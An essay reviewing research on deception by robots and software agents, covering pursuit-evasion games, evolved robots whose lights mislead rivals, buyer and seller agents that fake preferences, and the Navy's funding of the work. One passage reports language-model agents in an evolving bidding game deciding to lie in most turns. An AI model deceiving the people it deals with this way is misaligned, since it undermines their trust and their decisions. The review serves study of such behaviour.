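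| Revealing movements so far | Belief in Calais | Where the pursuer should aim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8.0 km from the midpoint, towards Normandy |
| 2 | 0.31 | 3.8 km from the midpoint, towards Normandy |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.8 km from the midpoint, towards Calais |
| 8 | 0.97 | 9.3 km from the midpoint, towards Calais |

The evader can delay this learning by flying towards the midpoint, because it is about equally likely to do so whichever destination it has chosen. In the simulation, it turned towards Calais about halfway through, since a later turn would have required a demanding dash. The pursuer then quickly learned the destination and got close to the evader by the end, whatever it had believed at the start. The deception sent the pursuer on a detour but did not prevent the interception.

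To calculate the drones' movements, Huang and Zhu use a linear-quadratic game. "Linear" means that the next positions depend on the current positions and the robots' actions in fixed proportions, plus noise. "Quadratic" means that costs depend on squares, so twice the distance or effort costs four times as much:

next state = A × current state + B₁ × pursuer's action + B₂ × evader's action + noise

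pursuer's final cost = d × (distance from the evader)²

The letters A, B₁, B₂ and d stand for fixed numbers or tables of numbers. The pursuer also pays for effort at each stage before the last, and its full cost function includes a smaller credit for the effort it forces on the evader. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which neither robot can lower its own expected cost by changing only its own plan. In this type of game, a computer can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last stage. Each robot's best action is then a simple formula:

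action = M × current state + c

M and c depend on the robot's type and on the current beliefs.

Huang and Zhu simplify the calculation further. The robots plan as if everyone's beliefs will stay fixed, make one move, update their beliefs and plan again. This makes the problem manageable but omits a central part of deception, because the evader never considers how its current move will change the pursuer's later beliefs. Its ambiguous route comes from the objective Huang and Zhu gave it, which penalises distance from both harbours until the final stage, when only the real one counts. The model therefore shows how to carry out a deception efficiently and how to respond to one, but not that a rational evader would choose to deceive. A fuller equilibrium would include the effect on future beliefs, but Huang and Zhu consider it too difficult to compute without approximations or extra assumptions.

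The results for the pursuer are more useful. Huang and Zhu compared its strategy with copying the evader's path one stage behind and with waiting until it was sure of the destination. Both alternatives performed much worse. Waiting performed worse the later the pursuer learned the destination, and it did worse than copying if the pursuer learned it only after stage 34. A pursuer should therefore act on a partial belief and correct its course as it learns.

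The pursuer can also keep its manoeuvrability secret. Passing as the other type benefited a slow pursuer but not an agile one. When the two types differed only slightly in manoeuvrability, the evader could not tell them apart within 40 stages. A pursuer's type is easiest to hide when the possible types behave alike, but hiding it often brings the least benefit in that case.

### The Price of Deception

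Huang and Zhu propose a single number for the overall effect of deception:

Price of Deception = (weighted cost with all types known + η₀) / (weighted cost with private types + η₀)

The designer chooses how to weight each robot's cost, and η₀ is a positive constant. In a hypothetical example, the evader's cost falls from 100 to 70 when the types are private, while the pursuer's rises from 60 to 80. With equal weights, the average cost falls from 80 to 75. If η₀ is 1, the Price of Deception is 81/76, or about 1.07.

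The name is misleading, because a value above 1 means that deception has lowered the combined cost. The value also may not show whose cost rose. If the designer gave all the weight to the pursuer, the same figures would give 61/81, or about 0.75. In the chase, with equal weights, Huang and Zhu found that the value can exceed 1 and that it changes little with the pursuer's initial belief or manoeuvrability.

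A combined cost makes sense for robots with different owners working on a shared task, one of the uses Huang and Zhu have in mind. It is an odd measure for a military chase, where neither side wants to save the other's fuel. Still, the two sides' interests were not completely opposed, since the pursuer's learning reduced both sides' costs when its initial belief was not too far wrong.

### When a signal stops deceiving

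The four systems make very different assumptions about what each side knows.

| System | What the mark knows | What the deceiver learns about the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek | What its sensors detect, which it believes | Which sensors it has |
| Ayub and colleagues' simulator | Whatever it remembers from earlier rounds | Nothing |
| *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning* | The route and true goal of each earlier trip | Its probability for each goal, after each trip |
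| Huang and Zhu's game | The possible types and how each would behave | Clues to its type, from its movements |

The original hiding example shows what happens if the mark understands the deceiver completely. If every robot lays false tracks and soldiers know it, they search the other place, and the robot gets 2 instead of 18. If robots respond by leaving accurate tracks, soldiers will learn to follow them. The only stable arrangement is for the tracks to be false half the time. The tracks then carry no information, so the soldier can only guess, and the robot gets 10 on average, the same as if it had left no tracks. Neither side can then gain by reasoning another step ahead.

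Deception can survive between rational opponents if enough signals are honest for some other reason. Suppose 70% of robots can't fake a trail and always leave honest tracks, while the other 30% always lie. A soldier who knows these figures but can't tell the robots apart should still follow the tracks. His expected payoff is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 2 = 13.2 if he follows them, and only 6.8 if he does the opposite. Every lying robot therefore gets 18. This resembles the limited bluffing that Johnstone and Grafen thought could persist in animal signaling.

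Lying stops helping robots once too many of them do it. If only 40% of robots were honest and all the others lied, the soldier would do better by going the opposite way from the tracks. In equilibrium, the robots that can lie do so five times in six, so the tracks are right exactly half the time and those robots' expected payoff is again 10. An army that enabled every robot to lay false trails would therefore eliminate the advantage the first few had.

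The soldier in the 70% case is right about the odds and wrong only about the particular robot in front of him. The pursuer that starts out 90% sure of Normandy, by contrast, bases its belief on intelligence that the evader's side planted. A fully rational pursuer would allow for the possibility of planted intelligence before the chase began. In Huang and Zhu's game, the pursuer starts with the wrong belief and has to correct it during the chase, while the evader uses up the time.

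## False signals that nobody programmed

Designers intended most of the deception described so far. Shim and Arkin's squirrel robot follows a scripted rule. Wagner and Arkin's hider, Huang and Zhu's evader and the planners that hide a goal do much more calculation, but their designers still set them the task of misleading someone.

Deception can also appear in systems that nobody designed to deceive. Designers who use selection or training score robots on a task such as finding food and keep whatever behaviour scores best, which may include misleading signals. A robot that plans over another agent's beliefs predicts how that agent will interpret each possible action, and picks a misleading one if that brings the most reward.

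### Robots that evolved with lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues let simulated robots evolve in a square arena three metres wide. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for the same time at the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue light, visible to the other robots, without losing points. Each colony had ten robots, but only eight could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

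The controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs. The inputs were the red and blue light in each of four directions, contact with food and contact with poison. The outputs controlled the robot's two tracks and its light. The light came on whenever the weighted sum of the inputs was above zero, so a large negative weight on the food sensor could be enough to keep a robot dark while it fed. The only memory was a trace of the last contact with food or poison, which faded by half in about 0.7 seconds. No robot planned anything, and robots could detect one another only as blue light.

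The weights started random. In each of 500 generations, the researchers selected 200 of the 1,000 robots and recombined and mutated their genomes to create the next generation. Some colonies consisted of ten clones and others of ten unrelated robots. The researchers selected either the best individuals or all the members of the best colonies. They evolved 20 separate populations under each combination of colony type and selection method, along with control populations that had their lights disabled.

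| Colony members | Selection | What the light came to mark | Colony performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Food in 12 populations, poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Food or poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Food or poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Places away from the food | Lower |

A robot that attracts a clone to food may lose its place there, but the clone that takes that place carries the same genes. When the researchers select whole colonies, a robot's genes survive only if the colony does well, so helping unrelated robots also helps its own genes. Only the unrelated, individually selected robots were in real conflict over the food, and only their lights became misleading. This fits the conflict condition in Wagner and Arkin's test, although none of these robots calculated whether it was in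 conflict.

In all 20 of those populations, the robots tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, robots still tended to approach blue light, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that it happened in stages:

1. At first the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the area near the food also became the bluest.
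2. Robots that approached blue light found food sooner, so attraction to blue spread.
3. Once robots were attracted to blue, a robot that lit up far from the food drew competitors away from it.

Floreano and colleagues tested the second stage by forcing robots to flash at random, and these robots did evolve an attraction to blue. The account also implies that the attraction should weaken once the lights become misleading, and it did weaken significantly over the last 200 generations. The misleading lights worked much as false tracks do among mostly accurate ones, by exploiting a response that was usually useful.

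The researchers also loaded evolved controllers into physical robots, which behaved as they had in simulation.

### Hiding the food or advertising the wrong place

It is less clear that the lights far from the food were there to lure anyone. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, repeated the experiment with unrelated, individually selected robots and tracked how much the blue light revealed. At each moment, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue in them and noted which one contained the food. They then calculated

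information = (maximum uncertainty − actual uncertainty) / maximum uncertainty

The result is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters ranked by blueness, and 1 if the ranking always reveals the food's direction. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, which is about what it would be if the food were in the bluest quarter 52% of the time instead of 25%, with the other three quarters equally likely.

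Information then fell until about generation 46. The robots lit up less often, and the decrease was greatest near the food. After generation 52, they were less likely to light up near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

The robots mainly stopped lighting up where it would attract competitors, whereas selection should have made the lights elsewhere more common if they had been a lure. The remaining lights elsewhere could have been left over from the random flashing, because they did the robots no harm. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the robots were hiding the true more than showing the false. Wagner and Arkin say that the robots in the 2007 experiment signalled they were near food when they were not, which makes the lights sound more like lies than the 2009 results suggest.

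The robots also never hid the food completely. Mitri and colleagues suggest that as the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up near food loses less by doing so. Selection against lighting up near food then weakens until mutations reintroduce the behavior as fast as selection removes it. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold cut the rate of lighting up near food from 12% to 8%, as the explanation predicts. However, the light remained equally informative, because these robots were better foragers and crowded more densely around the food.

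### Relatives, strangers and blind robots

Real groups rarely consist only of clones or only of unrelated individuals. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. The groups now had eight robots, and six could feed at once. Relatedness correlated with how reliably the blue light indicated the food (0.58) and with the robots' performance (0.64).

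Other differences between related and unrelated groups might have produced the second correlation, so the researchers also evolved robots that could emit blue light but not see it. The correlation between relatedness and performance in these robots was only 0.12 and not significant (p = 0.15), so the advantage of relatedness came mostly through the signals.

Among unrelated robots, those that could see the light found food less successfully than blind ones (p < 0.001). This suggests that the lights misled the robots on balance, because robots could have ignored merely uninformative lights without doing worse. But unrelated robots in the 2009 experiment remained slightly attracted to blue light for hundreds of generations, which suggests that following it was still worthwhile. Both could be true if following a weak clue helps one robot reach the food before its rivals, while the extra crowding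 and pushing lowers the average success. Neither experiment measured whether this happened.

Counting a robot's signals would not reveal whether it was deceptive, because the same flashing rate could accompany either honest signals or useless ones. Groups of clones that lit up more often found more food (a correlation of 0.88), while groups of unrelated robots that lit up more often found less (−0.49).

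According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a swarm performs better on its user's objective when each robot's interest is more closely aligned with the group's welfare. In these experiments, the designers could create that alignment by using clones or selecting whole colonies, without adding any rule about honesty.

### A feint that comes from arithmetic

A planning robot can arrive at deception much faster. Consider an invented example in which a robot has to pass through one of two gates and a guard can cover only one of them. The robot wins 10 if the guard picks the wrong gate. Going directly to its gate costs the robot 4. A feint, in which it starts towards the other gate and then turns back, costs 6. The guard goes to the gate that the robot's first move suggests with probability q, and to the other gate otherwise. The robot's expected rewards are:

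direct route = 10(1 − q) − 4

feint = 10q − 6

The feint is better once q is above 0.6. If the guard is instead a helper, and the robot wins 10 when they both pick the same gate, the direct route is worth 10q − 4 and the feint is worth 10(1 − q) − 6.

| q | Guard: direct route | Guard: feint | Helper: direct route | Helper: feint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
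| 0.8 | −2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| 1.0 | −4 | 4 | 6 | −6 |

The same program feints to a guard who follows its first move 80% of the time and drives straight when the same person is a helper. It predicts what the other person will do after each first move and picks the route with the higher expected reward. It contains no rule about deceiving guards or being honest with helpers.

The point at which the feint starts to pay depends entirely on the costs and the prize:

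q = 1/2 + (extra cost of the feint) / (2 × prize)

In this example, the robot does better by feinting if the guard follows its first move more than 1/2 + 2/20, or 60%, of the time. If the feint cost 10 more than the direct route, the robot would never do better by feinting, however easy the guard was to fool. If the prize rose to 100, the robot would feint to any guard who followed its first move more than 51% of the time. An engineer who changed the prize for some unrelated reason could therefore make the robot deceptive without changing the code that chooses its routes.

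### Buyers and sellers who model each other

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed q in that example with a reasoning opponent. Its simulated agents are a buyer and a seller, not robots, but the buyer's movements reveal its preferences, much as movement can give information about where the robots that hide their destinations are going.

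In the first of three stages, the buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining the fruit's value to the buyer minus the distance walked. The seller sees this choice and knows both distances, but not the buyer's preferences. In the second stage, the seller sets a price for each fruit. In the third, the buyer buys one fruit and gains its value minus its price, and the seller gains the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

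The agents differ only in how they model each other. Each assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it.

| Level | Agent | Model of the other agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | None | Takes the better deal at each stage |
| 0 | Seller | A level −1 buyer | Infers preferences from the first choice and sets prices to match |
| 1 | Buyer | A level 0 seller | Considers how the first choice will affect prices |
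| 2 | Seller | A level 1 buyer | Discounts choices that the buyer might be faking |
| 3 | Buyer | A level 2 seller | Looks for ways round the seller's suspicion |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and that the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the agents always take the better option, unlike the simulated buyers, which sometimes choose the worse one. The level 0 seller knows that a naive buyer would walk 9 steps to the orange only if it was worth more than 9. A naive buyer would choose the apple if it was worth anything above 1, so the seller learns much less from that choice.

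| First choice | Gain at the first stage | Price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | About 5 | About 4.5 | About 4 |

A level −1 buyer walks to the orange because that is the better deal at the first stage. A level 1 buyer eats an apple it doesn't want. It gets 1 less from the apple than it would from the orange, but saves about 4 on the price.

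The level 1 buyers in the simulation did the same, nearly always taking the apple when it was no more than about 2 steps away, whichever fruit they preferred. When the apple was further away than the orange, they used a subtler trick. With the apple 7 steps away, a naive buyer is equally likely to choose either fruit if the apple is worth 7, but for a level 1 buyer the apple had to be worth about 7.5. The seller therefore underestimated how much the buyer liked apples and charged less for them.

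Alon and colleagues measured the deception by mutual information, which is how much the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences. In the simplified version, a naive buyer's choice reveals 1 bit if the fruits are equally far away, because the seller can rule out half of the buyer's possible preferences. With the apple 1 step away, the choice reveals about 0.47 bits on average. A level 1 buyer that always takes the nearby apple reveals nothing.

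The level 2 seller accounts for this trick. Every level 1 buyer would take an apple 1 step away, so the seller learns nothing from that choice and charges the same for both fruits. It does learn something if the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, since a level 1 buyer would do that only for a fruit it really liked. Alon and colleagues call this behaviour scepticism. They measured it by how much a seller's beliefs changed after it saw the buyer's choice, and the level 2 seller's beliefs changed less than the naive seller's.

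A sceptical seller isn't misled, but it still doesn't learn what the buyer wants. In the invented example, it would charge 5 for the orange, about as much as the naive seller did, and the buyer would still come out about 3 ahead of an honest buyer dealing with a naive seller. The level 3 buyer, which expects a sceptical seller, found only minor new tricks, mainly when the fruits were about equally far away. It mostly had to behave like the level 1 buyer, because the sceptical seller would have set a high price for a fruit the buyer had openly preferred.

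The first level of deception produced most of the benefit, and the first level of suspicion provided most of the defence. Alon and colleagues suspect that further levels bring diminishing returns, at least in similar settings. They attribute some of this to the level 2 seller's cautious pricing, so a different game could allow more deception.

More levels also require more computation. An agent at level k that considers M possible types of opponent has to solve roughly M^k planning problems. With ten types, that is about ten problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. A sceptical agent that overestimates a naive opponent also ignores honest information. In related work on repeated encounters, the researchers found that agents with misplaced suspicion stopped trusting each other and lost reward. People reason to a depth of about 1.6 levels on average, according to a study they cite, so a robot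 that prepared for a level 3 human would usually overestimate the person it faced. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), later work in the same framework, aims to mitigate deception by detecting anomalies in behaviour.

### Agents that put their plans into words

A language model can describe its strategy before it acts, which gives researchers another kind of evidence about where a deception came from. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), software agents built on language models compete by making bids, and their strategies evolve. The researchers used the agents' own reflections to classify the intention behind each bid. Under "neutral evolution", agents built on Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns, and those built on Qwen in 60%. The agents seldom refined an existing deception, but refinement became their main intention when the evolutionary process guided them towards deception.

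The researchers conclude that the agents lied deliberately rather than making things up by mistake. The reflections support this, because a model that got a fact wrong would have had no reason to describe the error as a strategy. But the reflections are weaker evidence of what caused the bids. A language model can give a plausible reason for a choice without having used it, and its training text contains many descriptions of bluffing.

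These agents also don't fit clearly into one of the three origins, because selection changed their strategies, as it did the robots' weights, but each agent could describe a plan to mislead. The agents had no bodies, so the results are weak evidence of how often a robot with a language model would lay a false trail.

### Whether a deceiver needs a theory of mind

The evolved robots challenge the view that deception requires a theory of mind. With only about thirty weights, they could hide food from competitors and shine lights in the wrong places. Primatologists who treat deception as a sign of theory of mind therefore need more evidence than a misleading signal that benefits the animal.

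One could reply, in line with the psychologists' definitions, that this was not deception, because none of these robots had a mind that could intend to deceive or hold a false belief. That reply is consistent, but it makes the claim true by definition, and it doesn't help someone whose robots are losing food because of misleading lights.

Camouflage poses a similar problem for the claim that a deceiver needs knowledge of its target. Wagner and Arkin replied that the camouflaged animal has "tacit and/or implicit knowledge" of what its predators can perceive. By the same reasoning, the evolved robots' weights contain tacit knowledge that other robots approach blue light.

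This reply would be empty if every successful deceiver counted as having tacit knowledge of its mark, because no example could then contradict the thesis. The blind robots make the thesis testable. If the weights reflect what other robots can see, robots should stop hiding the food when no other robot can see their lights. In the 2010 experiment, the lights of unrelated robots revealed the food more reliably when the robots were blind to blue. Selection had removed this information only where other robots could use it. The knowledge is real in the sense that the robots' behaviour depended on what their marks could see, even though no individual robot had worked anything out.

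The evolved robot can't adjust its signalling to a new audience. If the robots around it avoided blue light, it would do best to light up at the food to keep them away, but it would stay dark, and its descendants might need many generations to adapt. By contrast, a level 1 buyer would change its behaviour as soon as it had a new model of the seller, and the two-gate robot would switch from feinting to driving straight once somebody told it that the guard was a helper.

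So producing false signals doesn't require a theory of mind, but something like one is useful for choosing a new false signal for an unfamiliar target. Even then, a very simple model of the target may be enough. In the two-gate example, the robot represents the guard only by the number q, which could be how often guards have followed a first move in the past. It is more reasonable to credit the buyer with a theory of mind, because it represents what the seller will believe after seeing its choice.

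Studies of animals and children fit this view but don't settle the matter. Alon and colleagues mention research on birds of the crow family, which use tricks to hide their food when other birds are watching. Only birds that had stolen food did this. They might have learned from their thefts what a watching bird intends, or only that food hidden in view tends to disappear. Alon and colleagues also cite a study in which teaching children theory-of-mind skills led them to deceive constantly. That is stronger evidence than a correlation between the two abilities, but it shows only that theory of mind can help a child deceive, not that deception requires it.

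Alon and colleagues emphasise that their agents deceive because they have both theory of mind and conflicting payoffs. Theory of mind alone doesn't make an agent deceptive, since a buyer that wanted the seller to know its preferences could use the same model to choose the fruit that best revealed them.

### How much the designers had already decided

"Nobody programmed it" is true of these systems only in a limited sense. In the two-gate example, anyone who knows the prize, the costs and q can predict what the robot will do. The designer has specified the deception as surely as by writing a rule for it, though perhaps without realising it.

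Floreano and colleagues also created the conditions for deception. They made places at the food scarce, gave the robots lights they could use without penalty and, in one treatment, rewarded individual robots for outperforming unrelated ones. Selection was unlikely to favour advertising the food under those conditions. But the researchers didn't choose the signals and couldn't have predicted all the results. Populations with identical rules evolved opposite codes, some marking food and others poison, and the robots' continued attraction to misleading lights surprised the researchers.

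The work of Alon and colleagues falls somewhere between these cases. They stress that their agents only maximise reward, whereas earlier researchers had added a bonus for hiding information. That difference makes their result more interesting than that of a planner told to hide its goal. However, the designers gave the level 1 buyer an exact model of how the level 0 seller interprets choices and sets prices, so the buyer didn't have to learn any of this from experience.

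Whether a false signal helps the buyer depends on the accuracy of its model of the seller, as well as on the payoffs. Suppose that the buyer in the invented example expects a level 0 seller but meets one who ignores the first choice and always charges 5 for each fruit. An honest buyer would gain 0.5 from walking to the orange and 4.5 from buying one, for a total of 5. The deceptive buyer would still eat the apple it doesn't want, and finish with 4. Its payoffs conflict with the seller's just as they did before, but its false signal now leaves it 1 worse off than honesty would.

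## Why military sponsors paid for the research

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, helped pay for Georgia Tech's early work on deceptive robots through a grant for getting teams of unmanned vehicles to cooperate. The funding is fairly easy to trace, but it is harder to tell whether anyone in the Navy had asked for a robot that could deceive.

### A grant for teams of unmanned vehicles

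In their 2011 paper on hide-and-seek, Wagner and Arkin credit ONR's MURI grant N00014-08-1-0696 with supporting part of the work. Shim and Arkin credit the same grant for the squirrel robot, and Arkin credits it in his 2012 overview, which also covers the mobbing birds. In their 2009 paper on when to deceive, Wagner and Arkin instead name a project called Heterogeneous Unmanned Network Teams (HUNT), with the grant number BS123456, probably a placeholder they forgot to replace.

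The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a Defense Department programme in which the armed services choose research topics and academics propose ways to study them. In its call for proposals for 2005, the department listed 26 topics, including controlling swarms of vehicles "Inspired by Nature", and told applicants that the topic descriptions did not restrict their approach. According to Defense Industry Daily, MURI awards are typically larger and longer than traditional ones, and run for three years with an option for two more. The ten awards that the Air Force's research office announced in 2007 averaged about $6 million.

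The Navy's award was a little larger. Penn Almanac's *$7.5 Million Grant for Penn Engineering to Develop Cooperation Principles* announces five years of funding for eight universities, including Georgia Tech, led by the University of Pennsylvania. It mentions neither HUNT nor the grant number, but the sponsor, length and main universities match HUNT as described in ASU News' *Engineers seek out bio-inspired solutions*. A grant record, Arizona Board of Regents' *HUNT*, dates Arizona State University's part from May 2008 to December 2014, which fits the "08" in the grant number. Shim and Arkin also kept their squirrel-robot videos in an online folder named "hunt". The numbered grant, the $7.5 million award and HUNT are almost certainly the same project.

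According to Penn Almanac, the researchers would look for principles of cooperation in ant colonies, dolphins that fish together and human political coalitions. They would turn these into algorithms for planning and carrying out urgent missions with many different air and ground vehicles that could work with people. Stephen Pratt, the biologist on the project, told ASU News that one of ONR's long-term "grand challenges" was how to deal with many interacting, fairly sophisticated autonomous vehicles. Neither account mentions deception.

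Arizona State received $300,934, about 4% of the total. Deception was one subject in one laboratory's part of the project, so the Navy spent only some of the $7.5 million on it.

### How a project on cooperation came to include deception

The hide-and-seek work grew out of research on trust. Arkin's laboratory had been studying when a robot should trust a person, and Arkin calls deception "the dual of trust" because a victim has to trust someone before that person can fool him. Moving from trust to deception required little new theory. The matrices that describe a person and a robot cooperating at a chemical spill can also describe a robot hiding from a soldier, with a negative β to represent the conflict.

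Hide-and-seek is an odd result for a project on biologically inspired teamwork. It involves two opponents and no team, and Wagner and Arkin did not model their hider on any particular animal. The two later studies fit better because both began with animal behavior, and one was about mobbing, which animals do in groups.

Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine's *Arkin Studies Animals to Build Smarter Robots* (2014) presents the deception research as the latest in a series of animal studies. Arkin's group started with lekking, in which male birds gather around an especially attractive male to meet females. This suggested a way to spread vehicles behind enemy lines without keeping them in strict formation. The group then modelled wolves hunting elk. The wildlife ecologist Dan MacNulty told them that each wolf acts for itself, though they had assumed that wolves coordinate their hunts. The group studied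 mobbing next, and by 2014 Arkin was looking "more broadly at robot deception".

Wagner and Arkin's first paper on deception credited HUNT in 2009, about a year after the project began, so deception was not as late an addition as that order suggests. It is less clear who proposed the subject. Arkin writes that the military was "the intended use of our research" because ONR was the sponsor, which explains why he had soldiers in mind but not whether ONR had asked for deception. Georgia Tech's 2010 news release includes a disclaimer that the content does not necessarily represent ONR's official view. If ONR gave its applicants as much freedom as the 2005 call did, the researchers probably chose deception themselves and ONR let them pursue it.

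The Navy doesn't seem to have been buying a finished capability either. Arkin described the work as basic research whose results would not depend on one type of vehicle. The Defense Department's technical archive also holds the 2014 squirrel report, with a notice approving it for unlimited public distribution. The report discloses the rule behind the false patrol, which the Navy is unlikely to have published if it planned to use it.

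### Hiding, guarding and bluffing

The researchers themselves suggested the military uses that appear in the papers and news releases. Each use extends one of their experiments to a battlefield.

| Suggested use | Research behind it | What it would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Hide from capture and send the enemy elsewhere | Hide-and-seek | An enemy who believes the trail and has little time to search |
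| Guard ammunition or supplies until reinforcements arrive | Squirrel robot | Reinforcements close enough for a short delay to matter |
| Feign the ability to fight | Mobbing birds | Enough other robots to make the bluff work |

The suggestion that a robot feign strength goes furthest beyond the evidence. In Georgia Tech's 2012 release, Arkin says that a threatened robot might pretend it can fight when it can't protect itself, because honesty "risks capture or destruction". The Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine gives the examples of a robot that is low on power or out of ammunition. But bluffing worked best in the simulation when it completed a mob, so the result gives little reason to think a lone robot's bluff would succeed.

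In 2009 Wagner and Arkin also mentioned police and security work, and suggested that their research might be used to advise people planning operations that depend on deception. A system that only gave advice would avoid many of the practical difficulties in their experiments, such as having to knock over the right markers. It would still need the outcome matrix and a model of the enemy, but a person could reject its advice.

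The law of war permits ruses such as decoys and false trails but forbids perfidy, which includes feigning surrender to kill or capture an enemy. None of the algorithms represents this distinction, so a robot using them would treat a white flag like any other signal, and a person might need to judge whether a deception is lawful.

### What the papers took from military writing

Wagner and Arkin support their claim that deception matters to the military by citing a report from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces. The report, *The Art of Darkness* (Gerwehr, Glenn and colleagues, 2000), aimed to explore how powerful deception could be against US forces fighting in cities and to assess how valuable it could be when US forces used it themselves.

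Wagner and Arkin likewise say that roboticists should study how to resist deception as well as how to deceive, but their own papers cover only the deceiver, and the seeker in their experiments has no defence. Shim and Arkin mention a 2010 study by Lisy and colleagues that approached the problem from the target's side, modelling an adversary who distracts a team of mobile sensors. For a navy planning to rely on large teams of unmanned vehicles, resisting such distraction is at least as pressing as teaching one vehicle to lay a false trail.

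Wagner and Arkin also take their description of camouflage from the RAND report. They discuss definitions of deception from a 1991 Defense Intelligence College paper on special operations and from Barton Whaley, but adopt neither. Military writing gave them a reason to study deception and some examples, but little of their method.

One military idea resembles the method. Shim and Arkin explain that a military deception often needs a "story", a detailed account of what the enemy should think so that he will do what the commander wants. The induced matrix is a very brief version of such a story. The squirrel robot, which has no partner model, has no equivalent.

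Shim and Arkin also cite RAND's second study of the subject, *Unweaving the web* (Gerwehr and Glenn, 2002), which used research on animal deception to investigate military deception in cities. The US Army sponsored the study, so another part of the US military was already paying to learn from animal deception years before the squirrel robot. Elsewhere, Shim and Arkin cite an article on spider-eating spiders to support a statement about the growing number of military robots. They presumably meant to cite the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems, which is also in their reference list.

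Arkin points out more than once that the US Army has a field manual on battlefield deception, and he treats this as a sign that deceptive robots could have a valuable role in war. The manual, published in 1988, also states that commanders use little deception and that the Army has forgotten many of the skills that once served it well. It is good evidence that the Army approved of deception, but also that approval alone does not lead commanders to practise it.

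### The public reaction and the researchers' reply

Georgia Tech's 2010 press release begins with a robot deceiving an enemy soldier, which it says sounds like a scene from a Terminator film. Some of the press took up the comparison. A writer for Wired suggested the researchers might have made "a terrible, terrible mistake". The Week's *Is teaching robots to lie a bad idea?* repeated that phrase and reported fears of a "Terminator 2–style apocalypse", although it also called the experiment simple.

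Some of the later coverage was calmer. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots learn deceptive behaviors from squirrels* observed that humans use this kind of deception all the time, "at least in the movies". Fox News compared robot deception to camouflage and repeated both Arkin's military examples and his ethical warning. It also overstated how advanced the research was by reporting that the team had studied whether a robot using the birds' bluff would survive, when Davis and Arkin had studied simulated birds.

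Arkin thought people praised or condemned the work depending on where they imagined the robots being used. He cited Sun Tzu's statement that all warfare is based on deception, and Machiavelli's view that deceit is honourable in war but detestable elsewhere. For uses outside war, he asked whether people have a right not to be lied to by robots. He did not decide between Kant's theory, which condemns lying, and utilitarianism, which might accept a lie that calms a disaster victim or helps a patient with dementia.

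In their 2011 paper, Wagner and Arkin address why anyone would build a deceptive robot. They assume that such techniques "can and will be further developed" and call their research a "stake in the ground" that indicates what is possible. They wanted people to discuss rules for deceptive robots before such robots arrived.

The first part of this reply could excuse almost any research, and each researcher who relies on it helps make the prediction come true. It is more persuasive here than it would be for a new weapon, because an experiment with two toy robots gave a would-be deceiver very little he didn't already have. The second part depends on the discussion taking place. In his paper on ethics, Arkin wrote that there were "absolutely no guidelines" for researchers in the field. In a later version, he kept that sentence but added that the engineering society IEEE had an initiative on the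 ethics of autonomous systems that was now considering the question.

Arkin also worried that the research might "leak" out of the military domain and that its use elsewhere could raise serious ethical problems. This is hard to reconcile with his laboratory's own plans to bring the research into civilian life. The 2011 paper proposes deceptive robots for search and rescue and for health care, and Shim and Arkin suggest that a deceptive robot teacher might help people learn. They had also begun to study whether a robot's deception could benefit the person it deceives.

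### Decoys on a battlefield full of sensors

Armies now use deceptive machines on a large scale, but people usually decide when and how to deceive. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes recent examples from Ukraine. Its author served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

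On the author's first mission, in January 2025, the Ukrainians did not know whether they still held a particular trench. Knowing that Russian forces were listening, the author radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check. The false call had revealed that the enemy held the trench. Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider could question the seeker directly. A real enemy wouldn't answer, but a false signal can still lead him to reveal the information.

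The article also cites Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to reinforce an enemy's existing belief than to create a new one. The probabilities in Wagner and Arkin's example agree with this. If a soldier thinks all three corridors are equally likely, it takes two false cues to make him 82% sure of the right-hand one. If he already thinks that corridor is 60% likely, one cue is enough.

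Cost matters much more in these examples than in the robot experiments. Russia sends unarmed drones along with its armed ones, each with a lens that makes it look similar to an armed drone on radar. An unarmed drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, so shooting one down costs the defender far more than the drone cost Russia. Ukraine responded with an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500, which can shift the cost advantage to the defender.

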